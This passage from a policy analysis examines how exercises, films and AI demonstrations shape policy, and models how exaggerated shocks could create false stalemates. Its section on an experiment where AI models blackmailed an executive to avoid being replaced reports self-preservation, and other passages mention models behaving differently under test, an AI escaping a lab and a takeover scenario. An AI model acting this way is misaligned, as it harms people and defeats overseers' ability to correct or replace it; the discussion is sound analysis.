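| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | A hurricane floods New Orleans | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | Drafted plans for rescue and medical care, but not finished those for transport |
| Exercise Cygnus, October 2016 | An influenza pandemic overwhelms Britain | COVID-19, early 2020 | Drafted emergency legislation, but left most of the lessons incomplete |
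| Crimson Contagion, January to August 2019 | An influenza pandemic spreads from China to the United States | COVID-19, early 2020 | Written up the findings, with little time to act on them |

Hurricane Pam was a planning exercise in which about 300 officials worked through a fictional storm that put much of New Orleans under water and killed more than 60,000 people. The organisers intended to complete the plans at later workshops. A Senate inquiry into Katrina found that the federal emergency agency had postponed one workshop because it couldn't find the money for travel, which was less than $15,000. The officials understood the danger, and some used the unfinished plans during Katrina.

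Cygnus involved about 950 people over three days. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. Officials had completed eight of these by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken many of the staff who would have worked on the rest. But the emergency bill that officials drafted after the exercise became a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in four days in March 2020. This is how Kingdon expected a ready proposal to work, with a draft already written when a real disaster, more than three years after the exercise, created the support to pass legislation.

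In the Crimson Contagion exercise, American officials imagined 110 million infections and 586,000 deaths. They found that federal agencies did not agree on who was in charge and that the country could not quickly produce enough masks and other supplies. Their draft report was ready in October 2019, about three months before the first American case of COVID-19. Officials could not have rebuilt a supply chain in that time, so it would be unfair to conclude that they ignored the exercise.

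Famous exercises are as unrepresentative as famous disasters. People remember Eligible Receiver because it was followed by a new command, and Hurricane Pam because it was followed by Hurricane Katrina. If officials quietly fixed a problem after an exercise and the disaster never came, few outsiders would hear of it.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) produced a modest result more quickly. It held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and a second that September with about 150 participants. In January 2025, it published a playbook explaining how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents. CISA used both exercises to develop the playbook but had announced it by the time of the first, so the exercises improved a document that was already planned. The playbook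 is voluntary, so it counts as adopted guidance rather than an enforceable rule.

Exercises seem best at work that needs agreement among the participants and little from anyone else. Funding, legal powers and obligations on companies require decisions by people who usually didn't take part.

### What participants and audiences learn

Few organisers measure how an exercise affects its participants. The World Climate simulation is an exception. Participants play delegates from different countries and negotiate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. A computer model then calculates the warming that would result from their pledges. The first pledges usually fall well short, so the participants have to negotiate again.

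Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 participants before and after 39 sessions of a climate simulation in eight countries. Afterwards, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency about it and expressed a stronger intention to act. Greater urgency was associated with a stronger desire to learn and act, but gains in knowledge were not. This supports the idea that people have to feel a warning as well as understand it. The gains were about as large among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, so the simulation may have reached people whose politics would normally make them resist its message.

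There was no control group, however, and the organisers surveyed participants soon after an absorbing experience. Most participants were not policymakers, and intending to act is very different from supporting a particular law. The comparison with AI exercises is imperfect because World Climate's feedback comes from a model that scientists have checked against larger climate models, whereas AI games depend on a facilitator's judgement about systems that nobody has built yet.

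About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on 20 November 1983. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze hoped it would win people over, and supporters of Reagan's arms build-up feared it would. Researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast found that it did more to make them think about nuclear war than to change which policies they wanted. An article by William Adams and colleagues, subtitled "The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama", reported very little change in opinion.

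One reason may be that both sides could use the film. Immediately after it ended, the network interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who presented it as a reason to support the administration's approach. Another may be that Americans already knew nuclear war would be terrible, so they may have learned little from the film. The same could apply to AI, since most Americans already want more regulation.

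Reagan had seen the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Nothing in the diary suggests that it changed his policy beliefs. In the same entry he wrote that he must do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and to prevent a nuclear war, and he had held both views for years. Some accounts cite his reaction as evidence that the film led to the 1987 treaty eliminating medium-range nuclear missiles, but he had already proposed eliminating them in 1981.

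### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

AI demonstrations differ from films because part of what the audience sees is real. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers gave AI models control of email at an invented company. In the main version, they told the model to promote American interests. It then read that a new executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

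The researchers tested 16 models from several developers, 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original instructions, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to them. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the models misbehaved.

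The researchers did not tell the models to blackmail anyone, but they deliberately blocked the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Models generally preferred ethical options when these were available. One model also misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training did not reliably prevent this behaviour, but poor evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office. Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests when it published the results.

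Anthropic explained the work as a search for early warning of future risks. A member of its alignment-science team later gave a more political reason in an interview with the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, quoted in Willison (2026). This person said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. The two purposes could both be genuine. But the speaker was anonymous and was describing the experiment after it had become famous, so the remark does not establish why Anthropic began it.

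The experiment drew headlines about a model that "resorted to blackmail", and people called the findings scary or wild (Fortune, 2025). The details about blocked alternatives were harder to fit into a headline. Anthropic had said that the scenario was fictional, but many people would have heard only that an AI had blackmailed someone. A simulated shock can thus be amplified without its creators saying anything false.

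Fortune also asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being equally open. That would do serious harm, because outsiders depend on developers for most of what they know about unreleased models. If publishing a worrying test result brings ridicule or bad publicity, a company can avoid both by not running the test or by describing it in duller language. The disclosure duties in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act reduce the problem, though neither law requires developers to stage this kind of experiment.

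### *AI 2027* and *Slaughterbots*

Written scenarios give an audience no real behaviour to examine, so they depend more on plausibility. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over the work of improving AI. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control, though very few of them hold power. Kokotajlo's team tested its ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises.

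In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government might pause AI development if it lost control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He had understood the warning, but his answer repeated the reason for racing that the story dramatises. This resembles South Korea's response to AlphaGo, when officials saw a display of powerful AI and concluded that the country needed more of it.

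The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, made the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell to promote a ban on autonomous weapons. In the film, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find and kill students and politicians, and at the end Russell asks viewers to support the ban. Campaigners showed it in Geneva that November, during the first meeting of a formal United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. Millions of people watched it online.

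Governments had decided to create the expert group in 2016, so the film didn't cause the talks. It didn't bring them to a quick conclusion either. In December 2024, seven years after the screening, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more consultations. The film gave a long-running campaign a vivid image, but it didn't change the interests of the military powers that opposed a binding treaty.

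Specialists also disputed the film's realism. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argued that governments were not mass-producing such drones to attack civilians and that defences against small drones existed. Russell and three colleagues replied that the technology was feasible and that defences would not protect everyone. The argument drew attention to palm-sized drones, although someone could reject that scenario and still want limits on larger weapons that choose their own targets.

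### Whether a warning has to be real

The campaigners' eight conditions for a warning shot include that it be visceral, and the Anthropic employee's remark suggests that an invented crisis could be visceral enough. Some evidence supports this. Participants in World Climate felt more urgency after a mock negotiation, *WarGames* prompted a president to ask a useful question, and *The China Syndrome* later helped Americans picture a real accident. But *The Day After* was very visceral for television and hardly changed which policies people wanted.

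The simulated shocks that led to policy change exposed real weaknesses, even when their stories were fictional. In a 1997 exercise that imagined a North Korean attack, the National Security Agency's hackers really did break into the Pentagon's networks. Officials could check the result, identify the faults and assign someone to fix them. The blackmail experiment partly meets this standard, because other researchers can run Anthropic's published code and see what a model does. *AI 2027* and *Slaughterbots* mostly don't, because sceptics can dismiss a forecast without having to explain a result.

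Exaggeration can make later warnings less effective. The best measurements of this effect come from weather forecasting. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes caused more deaths and injuries where forecasters had issued a larger share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly large difference between areas, was associated with roughly 12% to 29% more deaths. People had apparently become less likely to take shelter. An exercise that everyone knows is an exercise shouldn't have this effect, but a prediction that names a date might, and so might a demonstration that people remember as a real crime and later learn was a test.

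The evidence that exaggerated warnings about AI damage credibility is mostly testimony. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their language resembled religion or science fiction. This is his impression, and as Anthropic's chief executive he benefits from sounding more reasonable than other people who warn about AI. His own company also produced the blackmail story. Opponents have made the same complaint about Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of using "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would suit it. Sacks already opposed such rules, so his accusation doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings had lost it any support. Researchers could test for the effect by showing people an exaggerated AI warning, correcting it, and then measuring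 how seriously they take a second, accurate one.

Real events can also restore the credibility of demonstrations. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Anyone who had dismissed the blackmail experiment in 2025 because no model had behaved that way outside a test then had less reason for confidence. The cases differ, but in both, models did harm while pursuing a goal people had given them.

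Rehearsing the wrong crisis may be the greater danger, because nobody notices the mistake until a real crisis arrives. Britain had prepared mainly for influenza, and its official COVID-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic. Because influenza spreads so quickly, planners expected to treat the sick and manage the deaths, and they gave much less thought to stopping transmission through mass testing or lockdowns. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. The exercise raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it was smaller than Cygnus and had much less influence on planning.

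The AI exercises of 2025 and 2026 could mislead governments in the same way. In both RAND scenarios, participants decide how to respond to damaging cyberattacks that are already widespread. The Hugging Face breach, however, began inside a developer's own tests. A government that had planned only for FlowGPT might have watched for criminals misusing a released model and missed a model escaping from a laboratory. Some preparations, especially independent experts and a duty on developers to share information, would still have helped because they don't depend on how the crisis starts.

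Organisers can limit this risk by simulating several different crises and prioritising measures that help in most of them. They can also invite people who think the scenario is wrong. An AI exercise that included a sceptical company lobbyist, a bank regulator and a supporter of open models would be more awkward to run than one for people who already worry about loss of control. But it would be closer to the professional forum where, according to the coalition framework, opponents can be expected to learn from each other, and it could expose faulty assumptions before a government built its plans around them.

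## Whether a shock can create a false impression of stalemate

Opponents in a policy dispute may compromise once each side concludes that it can't win, even if they still disagree about AI. A real or simulated shock could convince them of this even if it isn't true.

### The hurting stalemate

The idea of a hurting stalemate comes from research on how wars end. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argues that warring parties start serious talks only when they believe both that they are stuck in a painful deadlock they can't escape by fighting harder and that the other side is also willing to look for a negotiated way out. Even then, talks may not begin unless the parties or a mediator takes the opportunity.

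In El Salvador's civil war, a shock helped create these beliefs. In November 1989, rebels fought their way into the capital in their largest offensive. They failed to set off an uprising and learned that they could not overthrow the government, while the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. The UN mediator, Alvaro de Soto, later described the offensive as the point at which serious negotiation became possible. In South Africa, both sides negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because they feared a coming catastrophe, not because of the casualties they had already suffered. The South African case is closer to AI, where the worst feared harms have not happened.

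Zartman treats a hurting stalemate as a matter of perception. It exists if the parties believe they are in one, "no matter how flimsy the 'evidence'", and even strong evidence has no effect unless they believe it. Outsiders can therefore try to create the perception. In 1995, NATO bombed Bosnian Serb positions, and American negotiators told the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, that his own side had probably conquered as much territory as it could. Nobody can be sure the negotiators were right, because the fighting stopped. Mistaken stalemates are hard to identify because a party that settles never finds out whether it would have won.

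The advocacy coalition framework borrowed the idea of a hurting stalemate to explain when opponents negotiate. It lists nine conditions that help them do so, including trust and broad representation, and Weible and Nohrstedt call the hurting stalemate the most important. In the framework's version, neither coalition can accept the status quo or turn to another venue.

That is rare in American politics. Supporters of AI limits who lose in Congress can turn to other venues, and many of their opponents are content without a federal law. By this definition, American AI policy was not in a hurting stalemate at the end of 2026.

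### Mistaken participants and mistaken observers

A false impression of stalemate can involve either of two mistakes. Participants may settle too early because they wrongly think they can't get a better deal than the one on offer. Observers may think policy is stuck when it is moving, and so stop trying to change it or wait for a disaster to break the supposed deadlock.

A shock can mislead observers by raising their expectations. After the Hugging Face breach, three bills appeared in Congress and none reached a vote. Anyone who followed only those bills could have concluded that the whole dispute was deadlocked, even though California and the White House were both acting. Chatham House's claim that binding international coordination on AI is "close to impossible" is harder to judge. It would be mistaken if the United States and China would both accept some limit that nobody has yet proposed.

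How people describe a shock may also influence whether it leads to deadlock or change. In *Policy Stalemate and Policy Change in Israel's Water Sector 1970–2010*, Menahem and Gilad (2016) examine four decades of Israeli water policy, in which a stalemate persisted despite known damage. They argue that shocks alone explain neither stalemate nor change, and that an explanation also needs to include the stories coalitions tell in public. After an AI accident, one coalition might say that everyone now needs a compromise, while another might say that the accident proves its opponents can't be trusted.

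### How an exaggerated shock could produce a deal

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A coalition wants a licensing law for frontier AI, and its opponents offer a weaker law instead. For the coalition, the value of refusing the offer and holding out is

H = pW + (1 − p)S − c

where p is its chance of winning, W is the value of winning, S is the value of the status quo, which continues if it loses, and c is the cost of the fight. The coalition should accept a deal only if the deal is worth more than H.

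Suppose the coalition has a 40% chance of winning, a win is worth 10, a loss leaves the status quo, worth 0, and fighting lowers the payoff by 0.5. Holding out is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the coalition refuses a deal worth 3. Now suppose an exaggerated shock makes the status quo seem much more dangerous, worth −4. Holding out now seems worth only 4 − 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the coalition accepts the deal. It believes it is in a hurting stalemate, although its real prospects have not changed.

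The exaggeration does not have to be large. The coalition would accept the deal if the status quo seemed worse than about −0.8, if the coalition's chance of winning seemed lower than 35%, or if the fight seemed to reduce its payoff by more than 1.

| What the coalition believes | Chance of winning | Value of the status quo | Value of holding out | Response to a deal worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
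| The truth | 40% | 0 | 3.5 | Refuse |
| The danger is greater than it is | 40% | −4 | 1.1 | Accept |
| Opponents are stronger than they are | 30% | 0 | 2.5 | Accept |
| The danger is greater, and the shock has improved its chances | 60% | −4 | 3.9 | Refuse |

The last row matters because a frightening event can make victory seem more likely as well as more urgent. If the coalition thinks the public is now on its side, it may hold out for the full licensing law. With the status quo at −4, it would refuse the deal if it thought its chance of winning was above about 54%.

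The shock could also make the deal less attractive. If the weaker law prevented only half of the additional danger, its value would fall from 3 to 1, slightly less than the 1.1 that holding out seems to be worth, so the coalition would still refuse. People who become more afraid of AI may therefore be less willing to accept a weak law.

Exaggeration can also weaken the bargaining position of the people who believe it. Before the shock, opponents had to offer the coalition more than 3.5. Afterwards, an offer slightly above 1.1 would be enough, and opponents who knew this could weaken the law further. Campaigners who exaggerate a danger would therefore do better if the exaggeration frightened only their opponents or undecided legislators, but they can't easily control who believes it.

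A deal that rests on a mistake may not last. Once the coalition learned the truth, it would again value holding out at 3.5 and would have a reason to reopen the dispute. Zartman expects agreements to be unstable when the pain of a stalemate is the only reason to keep them, and thinks the parties must also find something attractive in the settlement itself. For an AI company, the attraction might be one national rule in place of many state rules.

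The formula assumes that people weigh what they stand to gain and lose, but pain can also strengthen resistance. Zartman's example is the hostage crisis that began in 1979, when Iran held American diplomats. American officials expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iranian leaders took it as proof that the United States had not repented, and came to see holding out as an achievement in itself. In the AI dispute, someone who sees limits on AI as surrender to China, or any compromise as a step towards extinction, might likewise respond to a shock by fighting harder.

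### The devil shift and other misperceptions

Participants can misjudge their opponents as well as the danger. The coalition framework predicts a "devil shift", in which they exaggerate their opponents' power and malice. Exaggerating opponents' power makes a deal more attractive because winning seems less likely, but exaggerating their malice makes a deal seem less safe because they might break it.

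Suppose the coalition in the example thinks there is only a 60% chance that its opponents will honour the deal, and that a broken deal would leave it with the status quo, worth −4. The deal is then worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−4) = 0.2. Holding out still seems to be worth 1.1, so distrust leads the coalition to refuse a deal that the exaggerated shock would otherwise have led it to accept.

Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2016), in *Dealing with Bad Guys*, examined nine policy processes in Switzerland and found more evidence that people exaggerate their opponents' malice, which blocks deals, than that they exaggerate their opponents' power. Interest groups and parties were more prone to the devil shift than state bodies were. If these findings hold for AI policy, the devil shift is more likely to prevent a compromise than to push somebody into one by mistake.

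It is hard to prove that anyone in the AI dispute is subject to the devil shift, because that requires knowing what their opponents really want. For example, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. This would be an instance of the devil shift only if the accusation was wrong or exaggerated, and outsiders can't observe the company's motives.

Politicians' beliefs about voters are easier to check. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American state-level politicians and compared their estimates of opinion in their districts on nine issues with what people there wanted. Politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans more than Democrats. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues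 (2023) found a similar bias among most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

Neither study asked about AI, where the conservative position is less clear than it is on guns or taxes. But if Republican legislators make a similar mistake about AI, they may assume their voters oppose rules that most of those voters support. Navigator Research put the share of Republicans who want more regulation of AI at 61%. A legislator who thought it was only 35% would see a bill as hopeless, even if the main obstacle was that legislators had misjudged their voters. A shock could correct this mistake by prompting voters to speak up, or make it worse if one organised group made most of the calls to legislators' offices.

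The public makes similar mistakes about its own views. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported several major climate policies, but that Americans on average estimated this support at only 37% to 43%. Someone who supports a policy but thinks few others do has less reason to campaign for it, and an observer could mistake the resulting silence for stalemate.

### Simulated blocs that would not move

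Researchers can't rerun a real dispute with a larger or smaller shock, so some have tried computer simulations. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used language models as agents to play the people and organisations affected by AI policies. In one case study, 13 agents represented parties with a stake in the October 2022 export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China. These included the US and Chinese governments, chipmakers, AI laboratories, the European Union and Taiwan. Each agent had a profile, based on public records, that set out its objectives and the points on which it would not compromise.

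In ten rounds of trying to persuade one another, the agents changed their stance in only 1 of 370 moves with one language model and 13 of 390 with another. Their positions followed their interests more than their nationality. Companies on both sides wanted looser controls, the two American political actors wanted to expand them, and Taiwan and the Chinese government preferred to keep them as they were. For the Chinese government, the controls justified its drive for self-reliance.

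In another version, the agents could commit to joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions in six rounds, and none included both an American and a Chinese member. The researchers then required each agent to include a rival in its proposals, and 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both countries. The agents agreed, for example, to permit trade in a class of less powerful chips that both sides could verify, but their agreements did not cover the most advanced chips.

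The later deals suggest that an observer of the first 77 coalitions might have seen a false stalemate and wrongly concluded that the blocs could not agree. But Le and colleagues call the contrast "a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding". The experiment did not include a shock or measure whether the agents thought they could win, so it can't show whether an exaggerated event would make them settle.

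### Politics or the model's design

The agents may have held their positions partly because of how the researchers built them. An agent whose profile lists points it must not concede will probably not concede them. Agents also had little to learn from one another when they all saw the same evidence. In other tests on the same benchmark, agents that each held private information revised their stances after one exchange.

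The real dispute has been less rigid than the simulated one. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. That November, the two countries suspended some of their newest export controls for a year. The simulation covered the 2022 rules and did not try to forecast these events, but they are a good reason not to conclude from the agents' deadlock that the governments are deadlocked too.

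Le and colleagues also checked some of their methods against real outcomes. A single language model that considered all the actors together predicted whom a policy would help or harm better than separate agents did. It scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for separate agents and 0.70 for agents that had talked for three rounds. Simulating a realistic-looking argument between agents therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better forecast.

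A simulation of the US Senate produced agreement instead. In *Simulating The U.S. Senate*, Baker and Azher (2024) used the language model GPT-3.5 to play six members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The agents first disagreed about aid to Ukraine. Marco Rubio's agent pressed for military support, while Ron Wyden's raised concerns about needs at home. After the researchers introduced intelligence that Russia was about to overrun Ukraine, the agents agreed on military and humanitarian aid with conditions on oversight.

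Of these simulations, this one comes closest to testing a shock, but the test is weak. Baker and Azher report that such events "sometimes" led to bipartisanship, without giving a rate. A high-school government teacher and a former congressional staffer rated the Ukraine debates 8.1 and 6.8 out of 10 for believability. Nobody compared the results with real decisions, and a reviewer can find a debate believable even if real senators would have acted differently.

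The real aid package shows that a model of six senators could look right about the Senate and still be wrong about when Congress would act. The White House requested more money for Ukraine in October 2023 and warned in December that existing funds were about to run out. The Senate approved a package in February 2024 by 70 votes to 29, but the House did not pass the aid until April. Most senators were willing to agree, and much of the delay came from the House, which the simulation left out.

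Language models also tend to agree with one another. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) explain in *Digital Pantheon* that companies train the models to be neutral and helpful, which makes them poor at staying partisan, and that debate among several models can increase conformity. To simulate coalition talks after the 2019 Flemish election, the researchers retrained a model on each party's manifesto and taught it to prefer partisan answers to neutral ones. They also gave the agents passages from the manifestos to stop them conceding core promises. In early tests, an untuned model acting as chief negotiator favoured moderate parties, so the researchers replaced it with one trained on the largest party's manifesto.

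These choices can make the same kind of agent more agreeable or more stubborn. The Senate agents may have compromised because GPT-3.5 tends to, and the chip agents may have refused because their profiles specified where to stop. Without a comparison to real negotiations, we can't infer much from either result about whether a shock produces agreement. Van Mulders and colleagues compared simulated provisions with a real coalition agreement and found that those with a clear source in a manifesto were more likely to appear in it than invented ones.

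Simulated agents may also react to pain differently from people. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that language models are less averse to losses than people are and value immediate rewards more. In the worked example, weaker loss aversion would make an agent less troubled by a status quo of −4 and more likely to hold out, while a stronger preference for immediate rewards would make it more likely to take the deal. These two errors could cancel each other out, but that isn't a safe assumption.

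### Models that follow fixed rules

Older kinds of simulation avoid the quirks of language models by giving every agent a simple rule. In *Polarization and tipping points*, Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021) investigated why the COVID-19 pandemic had not united American politicians. Their simulated legislators moved towards others with similar views and away from those they disagreed with. The researchers varied how much disagreement the legislators tolerated and how strongly they identified with a party, then introduced a shared threat.

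Past a certain level of polarisation, the threat no longer brought the legislators together. Rensselaer's *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, a university press release, explains that in some settings even the strongest shock to the 100 legislators failed. Lowering partisanship back to its earlier level did not necessarily restore cooperation, because polarisation was easier to create than to reverse. If politics works like this, an AI disaster could unite legislators only if it came before the parties had divided over AI.

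Models with different rules reach different conclusions. *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline* treats polarisation as a coordination problem, in which most people would gain from cooperating but nobody wants to go first. An external event such as a war may then be necessary to escape it. In *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, two groups can come close to agreement and suddenly split, because each reacts against a choice once it becomes popular with the other. An observer could therefore expect a deal just before the groups split, which is the opposite mistake to seeing a false stalemate.

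All three models can show what follows from an assumption, but not which assumption fits Congress. None of them addresses whether an exaggerated shock has a different effect from a real one.

Officials could nevertheless mistake a simulated deadlock for a real one. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, cite warnings that such simulations can make speculation look concrete and give decision-makers misplaced confidence. They earned the trust of a university's emergency planners by starting with scenarios that the planners could check against reality. Their simulation eventually covered 13,000 people at a graduation ceremony and influenced evacuation procedures and volunteer training. The planners can compare the simulated crowd with a real one every year, but if nobody has tried to negotiate a treaty, officials have no real talks to compare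 with the simulated ones.

### How to test it for AI policy

There appears to be no published study that directly tests whether an exaggerated or simulated AI shock makes opponents wrongly believe they are in a stalemate. A reasonable test would recruit people who work on AI policy on both sides, such as legislative staff, lobbyists and campaigners. Researchers would show them a fictional country with a disputed licensing bill and a compromise on offer, and assign them at random to four groups:

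- people who read about no accident;
- people who read an accurate account of an accident;
- people who read an exaggerated account of the same accident;
- people who read the exaggerated account and then a correction.

Everyone would then estimate their side's chance of winning, the value of the status quo, the cost of continuing the fight and the chance that opponents would keep their word. They would also decide whether to accept the compromise. Because the country is fictional, the researchers could set the true values in advance, which would let them tell whether a participant had settled by mistake. They could also avoid deceiving officials about a real accident and explain the exaggeration afterwards.

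If readers of the exaggerated account accepted the deal more often than readers of the accurate one, and did so because they undervalued holding out, the exaggeration would have created a false impression of stalemate. If they trusted their opponents less and refused the deal more often, the devil shift would be the better explanation. The group that read the correction would show whether people change their minds again once they learn that the account was exaggerated.

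Finding enough participants would be difficult. If 35% of people accepted the deal after the accurate account and 50% after the exaggerated one, researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. When Jacobson and colleagues invited state legislators to take a survey, only about 2% replied. Students would be easier to recruit, but they aren't accountable to members and haven't been through years of conflict.

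Researchers could also survey both sides of the real dispute over the bills in Congress every few months, asking how likely each bill is to pass by a fixed date and what compromise they would accept. If another AI incident occurred, researchers could compare the answers from before and after it to see whether expectations had changed. The fate of the bills would then help them judge whose expectations were accurate. They could not separate the effect of exaggeration from the effect of the event itself by studying one incident, but they might be able to by studying several that were exaggerated to different degrees.
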